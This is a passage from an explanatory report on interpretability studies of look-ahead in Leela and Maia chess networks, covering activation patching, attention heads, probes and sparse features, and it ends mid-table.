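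The team set the thresholds by looking at puzzles, without tuning them to improve the experimental results. But they added the small network to the procedure after a disappointing start. Jenner recalls in a blog post that early results on ordinary tactical puzzles were noisy and often small, and that filtering immediately made them cleaner. Filtering is a reasonable way to isolate a mechanism, but the effect sizes below are for the filtered puzzles and would probably be smaller on the original 900,000.

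Filtering also changed the kind of puzzle in the set. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the originals. This usually happens when the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the example. Sacrifices may be harder for the small network. The average results therefore mostly describe sacrifices, and nearly all the effects are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the two moves land on different squares.

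### Changing one square at a time

Activation patching requires a corrupted copy of each puzzle in which the winning move no longer works. When the team patched in activations from an unrelated puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, so they needed a copy that differed from the original in one small but decisive detail.

They wrote a program that tries a few hundred changes to each board. It can add or remove a pawn, or move any other piece to an empty square. It keeps a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move falls below 10% while the small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. It also rejects changes that make the position much better for the player, for instance by leaving the opponent's queen open to capture. Of the remaining changes, it picks the one that alters the small network's move probabilities the least. In the example, the change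 is at h6, between the rook's destination and the king, where any piece would block the checkmate.

The team then ran Leela on the original board and overwrote its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the corrupted board. They repeated this for every square and layer. In the example, overwriting had the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in the late layers. Averaged over all the puzzles, the largest effect likewise moved from the altered square to the third move's target and then to the first move's target.

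The first and last stages are unsurprising. The altered square is the only place where the two inputs differ, so early on it has to account for the whole difference between the runs. The first move's target matters at the end because the network computes the move's score partly from that square. But nothing in the architecture gives h4 a special role. No piece has moved there yet, and it isn't part of the move the network has to choose.

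The effect was largest around layer 10, where patching the third move's target lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Suppose the move starts with a probability of 50%, so that its log odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. After the patch they are −1.88, and the probability is

$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.88}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 6.55} \approx 0.13$

or 13%. For comparison, the team took the remaining 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, and recorded whichever had the largest effect in each puzzle. The average of these maximum effects was 0.55, which would lower 50% only to 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because it sets one square, defined in the same way for every puzzle, against the best of 61 chosen afterwards. The third move's target still had more than three times the effect.

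The effect varied a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect, even after filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and thought they could explain them, though Jenner acknowledged that this might not convince readers. When there was an effect, it was often large. For example, a probability of 50% or 60% would fall to about 10%.

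The target square of the opponent's reply was not comparably important, even in puzzles where it differed from the target square of the first move. The team suggests that the reply may be too obvious to need much representation. Another possibility is that making the network miss the best reply does not lower its rating of the first move. The team doesn't know why the network seems to use target squares and not source squares.

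Patching shows that h4 holds information that matters for choosing the knight move, but not that this information is a plan to put the rook there, since a network that recognized the whole combination as a familiar pattern would also need information about h4. In the maze-solver, channel 55 marks the cheese in every maze, whereas in Leela the important square changes from puzzle to puzzle. An experimenter who wanted to read the future move would first have to work out which square to examine.

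### One entry in one attention head

Attention heads move information between squares, so they must be involved in moving it from h4 to g6. The team patched the output of each of the 360 heads, one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention entries was the one that moves information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time" because it goes from a later move to an earlier one, although it happens within a single pass through the network.

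The team tested whether this connection matters by setting that one entry to zero and leaving everything else alone. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, yet removing one can change its choice of move. The timing also fits the earlier experiment, in which the third move's target was important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target became more important after layer 12.

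Removing the entry lowers the log odds by less than 1.5 in most puzzles, whereas patching the third move's target lowers them by 1.88 on average. The two interventions are not strictly comparable, because patching inserts misleading information while removing the entry only takes information away. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the information leaves the square by other routes. Jenner and colleagues call L12H12 one mechanism for moving information from the third move's target to the first's, and note that other heads might also do this.

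The surplus of sacrifices matters most here because, when the first and second moves share a target, an attention entry linking the third move to the first move's square also links it to the second's. The head might therefore be connecting the third move to the opponent's reply. The team checked this in puzzles where the two squares differ. Cutting the connection to the second move's target had even less effect than cutting the one to the first's, which supports their reading that the head links the third move to the first. But in these puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 entries had a larger effect than zeroing the one they had singled out. They suggest that the head may have a different, apparently less important function there. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found that L12H12 matters most when the first two moves share a target.

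It is also unclear how the head picks out the right square. In most transformers, an attention entry depends on the vectors at the two positions it connects. Leela adds the output of a small extra network that receives activations from the whole board, so many parts of the board can influence where L12H12 draws information from. The team measured the resulting entries but did not try to explain them. Their experiments therefore show that L12H12 passes on information about a future move, but not that it proposes or evaluates that move. Since the third move's target is already important in layer 10, at least some of the computation that finds the move must happen earlier.

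The network uses this information both to choose moves and to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The estimate comes from the same 15 layers and a separate output stage. When the team repeated their experiments with the log odds of winning as the measure, they got similar results, and removing L12H12 lowered those log odds by 0.49. Another head, L14H3, was very important for this estimate but had not stood out in the experiments on moves.

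### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

L12H12 carries information from a later move to an earlier one. To judge whether the later move is good, the network would also need to work out its consequences. For example, a rook on h4 would attack along the h-file and give check. Jenner and colleagues looked for heads that might work out such consequences.

They found many heads whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. In a knight head, a square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. The team identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by looking through attention patterns in random positions. These 78 heads make up more than a fifth of the network's heads and are spread fairly evenly across its layers. The team left out kings because few of the puzzles begin with a king move, and left out pawns because they capture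 differently from how they move. The team found at most a handful of queen heads, and suspects that rook and bishop heads together cover the queen's moves.

The existence of these heads is weak evidence of look-ahead, because a chess player needs to know what each piece attacks now even if it never considers later moves. The network is also given some of this geometry, since its input includes, for every square, the other squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a newer Leela network after breaking its attention layers down into simpler units. One unit was active only on squares that the player's knight could reach, and on 61% of those. Others followed the king or a bishop. The specialization therefore occurs in more than one network,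 but these units follow pieces from their current squares rather than from squares they will occupy later.

To show that the heads also help with pieces that have not yet moved, the team chose puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that the third move would still have consequences to analyse. They zeroed the attention entries carrying information out of that move's target square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making the move. For example, if a rook was going to h4, they cut the connections out of h4 in all 29 rook heads. They kept the connection from h4 back to the rook's current square so that the network could still consider the move but would have trouble working out what the rook would do after it.

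In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Making the same cuts in heads for other kinds of piece had little effect, which shows that the network does not need every kind of connection out of h4. Cutting connections out of a random square also had little effect, so the rook heads are not simply fragile. The result makes most sense if the network is working out what a rook would do on a square where there is no rook yet.

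This intervention affects far more puzzles than cutting the single entry in L12H12 does, but it also removes dozens of entries in each of more than 20 heads, across all the layers. It is therefore better evidence that the network uses the consequences of the third move than that any one part computes them. Jenner and colleagues add that the piece-movement heads probably also perform many simpler functions, and that many heads involved in look-ahead may not specialize in one kind of piece. Removing the piece-movement heads would presumably also damage the network's processing of the current position, so they don't form a separable component for looking ahead.

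### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that the third move's target square matters, but not that the network encodes which square it is. To test whether it does, the team trained a probe to predict the third move's target when given the first move's target. They modelled the probe on the attention head L12H12, which often seems to identify the third move's target.

The probe computes a score for every square y on the board and turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

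$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^L)^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}^L + c\right)$

Here t₁ and t₃ are the targets of the first and third moves, and h with a square as its subscript and L as its superscript is the residual stream at that square after layer L, a vector of 768 numbers. The matrices U and V each reduce such a vector to 32 numbers. The probe computes a score by taking the dot product of the two shorter vectors and adding a constant c. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts U, V and c to make the correct square probable. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two vectors separately.

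In the example, the probe takes the first target square, g6, from the network's own choice of move. It then compares the vector at g6 with the vector at every square, and h4 should get the highest score. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, starts from h4 and predicts the square the piece will come from, which is d4.

The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the third move's target rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15%, so the probes' own training cannot explain most of that accuracy. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on 23,601 puzzles they selected by the same criteria, and their probes reached 90%.

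Accuracy can be so high partly because of the choice of puzzles. Every puzzle has one clearly best continuation, and Leela gives each of the player's moves in it at least a 50% probability when the position before that move is reached. No probe could predict the third move so reliably in a position with several reasonable continuations. The comparison with a random network also does not rule out that the trained network represents the current position in a way that lets a simple probe infer the third move, even if the network itself never computes that move from it.

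Jenner made a similar point to Filan, saying that the probe result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. When the team subtracted the direction the probe had found, the network often played worse, but so did other changes to the same activations. They did not show that they could replace the network's plan by adding a different future move and getting it to choose a first move to suit. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, could send their mouse towards cheese that was not there.

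### Look-ahead without a known algorithm

The probe and the interventions make a good case that Leela looks ahead in many of these puzzles. The first version of the paper called the findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead, and the final version changed this to "clear evidence". "Clear evidence" is more accurate, because the argument depends partly on there being no other good explanation for such specific effects.

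Jenner and colleagues do not claim to know what algorithm the network uses. Jenner told Filan that it might notice a desirable checkmate and then look for a move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and judge each by what could follow. Only the second possibility involves generating candidate moves and evaluating them, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

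They also don't claim that the network compares different lines of play. It could follow one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a safe move chosen by a rule of thumb. That would be look-ahead but arguably not search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, and the team briefly tested this on a few puzzles in which either of two first moves leads to checkmate. The network's estimate of its chances stayed high when they intervened on only one of the moves, but intervening on both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. The network seemed to represent that either move was enough to win. The team had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles, so they never made the test systematic, and they left it out of the paper.

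The paper makes no claim about ordinary positions either. Jenner informally observed that the mechanisms are "much less prevalent in random states", and notes that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. The paper also acknowledges that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

Redirecting a network's search by replacing its objective requires a part of the network that holds the objective. Jenner thinks it "quite unlikely" that Leela has one, because any search in Leela would be specific to chess, would probably rely on many rules of thumb, and could work without representing the aim of winning anywhere. This is an informed guess, since the team did not look for such a part.

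## Chess: how look-ahead varies across positions and spreads through the network

Jenner and colleagues drew most of their puzzles from one family, in which the player sacrifices a piece and then strikes elsewhere. L12H12 could therefore be a general mechanism for look-ahead or one specific to that kind of combination. Cruz repeated their experiments on the same Leela network after sorting the puzzles by type, and found that L12H12 is closer to a specialized mechanism. Lin and colleagues broke a newer Leela network into units much smaller than attention heads, and found that several layers carry nearly the same information about a single tactic and that largely different units support different candidate moves.

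### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move, alternating between the player and the opponent. Two moves get the same digit if they land on the same square. The knight sacrifice from the previous section, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, is therefore a 112 puzzle. Three-move puzzles fall into four sets. (A fifth label, 121, hardly ever occurs, because the player's own piece would normally still be standing on the first square.)

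| Set | What happens | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player recaptures on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | None stands out |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |

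Cruz ranked the heads by patching them one at a time with their outputs from a corrupted board. In set 112, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. L12H12 did not have the largest effect in the other three sets.

The network may still be looking ahead in sets 122 and 123, even though neither has a leading head. Patching the third move's target square still affected the choice of the first move in both sets, though less than in set 112, and least of all in set 122. Patching heads one at a time can also miss redundant ones. Jenner suggested to Filan, as a guess, that the network always looks ahead to some extent but that heuristics often settle the move anyway, so removing the look-ahead changes nothing.

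The result for set 111 is also less clear than it looks in the table. Little changed when Cruz cut the attention entries that L11H10 and L11H13 use to link the squares of different moves. Patching shows that something in these heads' output matters, but it may not be information about a future move.

Cruz's results support the original finding that the network seems to use target squares and not source squares. Cruz divided set 112 by how the source squares coincide and found no significant effect of patching these squares in any subset.

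### The same head at different points in a line

Longer puzzles help show what L12H12 responds to. In an 11223 puzzle, the player gives up a piece on one square, gives up another on a second square, and then lands on a third. The last three digits, 223, have the same form as 112, two moves later. L12H12 carried information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. Cruz proposes that the head responds to the 112 form wherever it occurs in the line, and more weakly to three moves on three different squares. When the form occurs twice, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

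If this is right, L12H12 connects moves that are related in a certain way, and it can do so at several distances rather than a fixed number of moves ahead. That is more general than a memorized response to one kind of opening sacrifice, but narrower than a search procedure, which should work the same way whether or not the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's move.

The rule fails for puzzles in the 12334 set, and in the 12344 set the head seems to have an entirely different role. Cruz examined every set with at least 50 puzzles, so the pattern isn't the result of picking favourable sets, but the rule came from the same data that supports it.

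In some puzzles, the network relies more on other heads. L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles, but in some five-move puzzles it carries information from the third move's square to the first's. When the line begins with a sacrifice and its fifth move returns to the first move's square (11231, for example), the network relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. L13H3 has a similar but smaller role in a few puzzle sets. L12H12 has larger effects when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 has smaller ones.

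This makes it hard to treat any of these heads as the place where Leela looks ahead. Monitoring L12H12 alone would reveal a lot of look-ahead in sacrifices that lead to mate, but much less in a quiet manoeuvre of the same length.

### How far ahead the network looks

Cruz reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This counts both players' moves, starting with the one the network has to choose, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence gets weaker with distance. The effect of patching the fifth move's target square varies widely between sets. The effect for the seventh move is small, though not negligible in most sets, and Cruz takes this to be near the network's limit.

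Probe results suggest the same. In 1123456 puzzles, where later moves all land on new squares, probe accuracy falls with each later move, and probes on the trained network predict the seventh move only slightly better than probes on a network with random parameters. Saying that the network looks "seven moves ahead" is therefore generous, and the evidence better supports five.

The selection criteria were also looser for the seven-move puzzles, because there are fewer of them. The small comparison network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, compared with 5% in the shorter puzzles, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious to that network. Some of the seven-move puzzles may therefore be easier to solve by pattern matching.

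The opponent's moves illustrate that a probe can find information without showing that the network uses it. In 12345 puzzles, a probe predicted both sides' moves with high accuracy, but patching the opponent's squares had little effect. The fourth move, which is the opponent's, was harder to predict than the player's fifth. The network may use information about the opponent's moves indirectly, in a way that patching a single square doesn't disturb, or it may hardly use it.

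### Two lines at once

Most of these experiments follow a single line of play. To look for search, Cruz needed positions in which the network was undecided between two lines. The requirements were strict:

- The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and had to be at least 70% sure of the next two moves in each line.
- The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares.
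- The puzzle's official solution had to be one of the two lines and could not end in checkmate.

Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

With two lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. The network's choice between two moves therefore depends partly on what could follow each. Jenner and colleagues had tried a similar test informally on a few positions. This more systematic version is the best evidence so far that Leela does more than follow one promising line.

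It is still some way from showing a procedure that compares lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that hurts B automatically helps A. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 40% and the other moves share 10%. If a patch halves B's weight and leaves everything else alone, the total weight falls to 0.8 and A's probability becomes

$p_A = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1} = 0.625$

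A's log odds have risen by about 0.51, although the network's assessment of A has not changed. Two independent calculations could produce this result, each scoring one first move by its own continuation, with the scores combined only in the final conversion to probabilities.

That would meet the definition of search, but unlike a chess program's tree search, the network would never use what it learned about one line to decide whether to explore another. Some of the evidence is also limited. The published comparisons use between 36 and 111 puzzles per set, the size of the effect depends on the set, and Cruz acknowledges being unable to tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

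L12H12 mostly treated the two lines separately, linking each third move to the first move of its own line. It also linked the moves of the official solution in positions where the network preferred something else, so its activity doesn't reveal which move the network will play. (The last layers can override a winning move that earlier layers favoured, as Sandmann and colleagues found.)

The separation did not hold in one case. Cruz found no Lichess positions where two different first moves each force mate, so composed some by hand. In these, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. The network may have been evaluating the two wins together, or behaving unreliably because the positions were unlike any in its training data. It did not always find either mate.

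### Breaking a network into smaller units

An attention head may perform several functions at once, and patching the whole head mixes their effects. Lin and colleagues tried to separate these functions in BT4, a stronger Leela network than the one in the earlier experiments. Both networks have 15 layers, but BT4 has 32 heads per layer and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per square. Without tree search, it solves 99.6% of Lichess mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

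The researchers trained a sparse replacement layer for every attention layer and every MLP in the network. Each replacement receives the same input as the original layer and learns to reproduce its output, using only 30 of its 16,384 units, called features, on any one square. Because so few features are active, each tends to respond to something a person can recognize, such as an enemy knight or the squares a bishop controls.

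In every layer, the copies account for more than 60% of the variance in the original's output, but they can still miss a substantial part of it, especially in the attention layers in the middle of the network. Some features have no clear meaning, and the descriptions of others fit only about 70% of the squares where they are active.

A reasoning pathway, in their terminology, is the set of features that most influence one particular move in one position, together with the links between them. To find it, they change the residual stream h at the feature's square to

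$h' = h + \alpha\, a\, d$

where a is how active the feature is and d is the direction in which it writes. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. They do this for each active feature, record how much the move's score changes, and keep the features with the largest effects. Then they remove earlier features and watch later ones, keeping a link when the later feature's activation changes by more than 10%.

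The method found look-ahead in the knight sacrifice from Jenner and colleagues' main example. While BT4 chose the knight move to g6, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and features in later layers, including layer 14, passed this information back to g6. In another position, a feature in layer 13 marked that a knight could defend h7 against mate, and one in layer 14 carried this information to the knight's destination square. These are single examples, but they show two networks handling future moves in a similar way, though part of the transfer happens in different layers.

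### A checkmate in one move

The most detailed case is a position in which White can mate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen, so the black king can't recapture. Black's rook on f7 would defend the pawn, but Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.75%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%.

Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Lin and colleagues intervened on these features and two others, and the results differed greatly.

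| Intervention | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Cut the three bishop features' attention entries from d3 to h7 | 23.35% |
| Subtract twice the three features' contributions (α = −2) | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for the enemy rook's coverage from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

Cutting the attention entries sharply reduced the three features' activations, but the log odds of the mate fell by only about 0.28. Without the bishop's protection the move would lose the queen, so the network must still have been getting information about that protection from somewhere else. Lin and colleagues explain this by redundancy between layers. The three features write in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97 (a value of 1 means identical directions, and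 random pairs average 0.17). If other layers also write in that direction, much of the information remains after the three contributions are removed.

The stronger intervention lowered the log odds by about 4.0. It does more than silence the three features, because subtracting their contribution twice pushes the residual stream past zero and can cancel what other features have written in the same direction. This fits the redundancy explanation. But such a strong push also creates activations the network may never normally produce, so the 0.7% doesn't measure how much these three features contribute. It does show that the direction matters a great deal, and the weaker intervention shows that the direction has sources besides these three features.

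This kind of redundancy complicates any attempt to disable a capability by removing the part of the network that appears to contain it. Researchers who tested only the first intervention might also have concluded that the network hardly processes information about the bishop.

The two remaining features had large effects on their own. Both belong to the first layer, so all later layers can depend on them. Copying the rook feature to h7 made the network treat the pawn as defended, and later features for an attack by the queen stopped activating. Removing the feature that detects the pawn on g2 had almost the same effect as taking that pawn off the board, even though it seems to have nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues think the pawn's presence makes the network overvalue defense.

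Cutting the pawn feature's attention entries had a far larger effect than cutting those of the bishop features, even though the pawn feature represents only where a pawn is. A single feature can therefore greatly change which move the network chooses without storing a plan or helping to build one.

### One pathway for each move

Lin and colleagues went beyond single positions by comparing the pathways of the network's two most probable moves. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the two sets share 13 features, they contain 187 distinct features in total, and the overlap is 13/187, or about 7%.

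| Positions | Average overlap | Roughly how many of 100 features the moves share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident: top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided: top move ahead by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly sampled features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

They also measured how strongly earlier features affect later ones. In confident positions, the average effect was 67.1% between features in the same move's pathway and 1.8% between features in different moves' pathways. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

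The figures for confident positions are the least informative, though they look the most striking. If the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second can't have a probability above 10%. Lin and colleagues mainly studied moves above 25% elsewhere because the measurements for less likely moves are noisier. A small overlap between a clear favourite and a very unlikely move is also little evidence of how the network compares two likely moves. The undecided positions are a better test, and the two moves still share only about 15 features in 100 there.

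Some of this separation comes from the architecture. The network scores a move from the vectors at its source and target squares, so information about different moves must end up in different places. Lin and colleagues found that the share of relevant activity on those two squares grows through the layers, reaching nearly all of it by layer 14. Moves that start from the same square overlap more, which also suggests that the architecture contributes to the separation. Separation in the early layers would be more surprising, but an average over the whole network doesn't show how much occurs there.

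These results may mean that look-ahead in Leela has no central module. The attention heads that matter change with the type of puzzle, several layers write the same information, and the network uses mostly different features to score two candidate moves. None of this resembles a single procedure that evaluates one line after another.

The other reading is that the network is modular in a different way, with a separable pathway for each candidate move. If the effects between pathways are as small as they appear, an experimenter could suppress the features that support one move and leave the network's assessment of the others mostly intact. A direct test would be to remove one whole pathway and check whether the other moves' scores stay about the same.

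The two readings are compatible, but a pathway is not a component in the sense that matters for inspecting or redirecting search. Researchers assemble it after the fact for one move in one position, and a different position needs a different pathway. Its features also serve other purposes. For example, a feature that tracks which squares an enemy rook covers presumably contributes to many moves in many games. Most features in a pathway describe the present board rather than future moves. The set of features and the rule that uses two squares to score each move stay the same across positions.

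### When the setting changes, so do the important heads

The important parts can shift even within one network and one position. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a chess rating as an input. Like Leela, Maia-3 gives each square its own position in the transformer. This also makes it convenient for the kind of analysis Lin and colleagues carried out. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a sparse replacement trained on Maia-3 yielded recognizable features for a wide range of chess concepts.

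Turning the rating up changes how the network plays without altering any of its parameters. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in a move's score. To summarize where the effects lie, Litman used their centre of mass,

$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$

where m is the total effect of the heads in layer ℓ. If half the effect came from layer 2 and half from layer 6, the centre of mass would be 4. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, it moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest ratings, in a network with only eight layers. Similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks moved by a little over half a layer, and even quiet moves and blunders shifted somewhat.

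A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. The effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew to between four and eight times their original size, and these heads ended up with 30% of the total for knight attacks. The later heads added to the early contribution rather than replacing it, so a researcher who tested only the low ratings would have named a different head as the most important.

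The type of tactic predicted the shift much better than the length of the calculation did. Compared with the network's best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three, differences too small to distinguish from chance. These results don't support reading the shift as deeper look-ahead, although stronger human players do plan further ahead.

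## Chess: whether look-ahead decides the move

The patching, ablation and probing experiments suggest that Leela represents future moves and uses them. A commenter on Jenner's blog post about the work objected that a network could produce all of these results by recognizing patterns several moves long, without calculating anything.

A network might learn when to play the knight sacrifice on g6 from patterns, without looking ahead. It might first learn that the move is often good when the black king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Training would then add exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. This network would still need information about whether the rook can use h4, so corrupting that information would spoil its choice of move, as it does in Leela. The commenter argued that the experiments show the information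 is present but not how it got there. Look-ahead is a general method that should work on combinations the network has never met, whereas a network that relies on patterns has to learn each one along with its exceptions.

Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, for their mirror image as well, or more generally that the h-pawn doesn't really protect g6 in any position of this kind, which would also cover captures on g6 by other pieces. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, because the attention heads seem to do the same job in a wide range of positions. The commenter regarded all of these possibilities as pattern recognition.

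### A test on composed problems

If Leela finds the first move of a mate because it has calculated the mate, it should also give itself a high chance of winning. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a blog post from September 2024, tested this prediction.

The test used composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games and which composers usually design to be hard to guess. The commenter downloaded 193,704 from a German chess composition association's website, removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. That left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to look for. The commenter therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

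Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It solved longer mates more often than short ones, although longer mates should be harder to calculate. Its average estimate of White's chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. The estimate also depended heavily on material, and fell to about zero when White was far enough behind, even in problems that Leela solved.

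The result on length is the least convincing of these. As the commenter points out, a short problem's first move is probably more surprising, because the composer has only a few moves to make the problem interesting. The small gap between 40% and 30% is a better argument, since a player who had seen a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning.

Jenner replied that many of the problems were probably too hard for Leela. It may have got the first move right because the move looked natural, in which case there is no reason for its estimate to be high. The look-ahead experiments had excluded such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. Jenner predicted that in the composed problems, the weak network would often give the right move a fair probability, and that Leela would sometimes play the right first move but go wrong later in the line. The commenter had also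 considered using a weaker network as a filter, but expected people to object that a larger transformer would naturally fail puzzles chosen because a small one failed them.

The commenter acknowledged that the results would also fit a Leela that relies mostly on pattern recognition and occasionally on look-ahead, but still denied that calculation accounts for a substantial part of its strength. Jenner thought one unusual kind of puzzle was too little evidence for that conclusion, but found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. By the end, Jenner knew of no experiment for which the two would clearly predict different results.

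### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used the logit lens, a technique the writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. (A logit is the raw score a network gives an option before converting the scores to probabilities.) The lens feeds the activations from a middle layer straight into the network's output stage, which gives the move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

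Leela needs a modified version of the lens because it rescales the residual stream after every addition:

$h_{\text{new}} = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha h + f(h)\big)$

Here f(h) is the output of an attention step or an MLP, α is a constant of about 2.34, and LayerNorm brings the vector back to a standard scale. To read out a layer, the team set f(h) to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling, and they did not train anything. Some other versions of the lens are trained to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the team wanted to find.

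A tournament between the readouts tested whether they were meaningful. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 993 after layer 5, and then only to 1,082 after layer 10. It reached 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Yet the middle layers' rankings of the legal moves have almost no correlation with the final ranking, and the order changes sharply only in the last few layers.

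### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose correct first move is the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the Lichess puzzles using the same kind of filter as Jenner's team and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played, so Leela can finish these combinations even though it does not choose the first move. The team found forgotten puzzles in all the other Leela networks they tried.

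In one of them, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8.

| Readout | Queen takes f1 (mates) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| After layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| After layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

In the top row, the capture already leads after layer 0, much too early for the network to have calculated the mate. The likely explanation is that early layers favour captures in general. Across the forgotten puzzles, 77.9% of the correct moves are captures and 76.9% are checks. A middle layer can therefore favour the right move just because it is a capture or a check, so the logit lens alone doesn't show that the network calculated anything. The jump from 60% to 88% at layer 12 is more suggestive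 of calculation, because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that links future moves to the present one.

### Look-ahead in the puzzles Leela gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three original analyses on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead contributes to these solutions. Leela doesn't play the correct move in these puzzles but still gives it some probability. If look-ahead supports the move, cutting off look-ahead should lower that probability.

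The network did look ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the target square of the third move had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as it does in solved puzzles. The team counted look-ahead as present if this patch lowered the log odds of the correct move further than 95% of patches to random squares did, and 85.9% of the testable puzzles met this standard. Removing the single attention entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In the mate in two, the same removal reduced the final probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

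Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Look-ahead may not explain all of this gap, since probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

These tests show that look-ahead is present and affects the correct move's odds, but not that it made the correct move the top choice in the middle layers. The team therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the top choice after layer 13, and counted how often different cuts made another move the top choice.

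| Attention entries removed | Correct move no longer on top |
|---|---|
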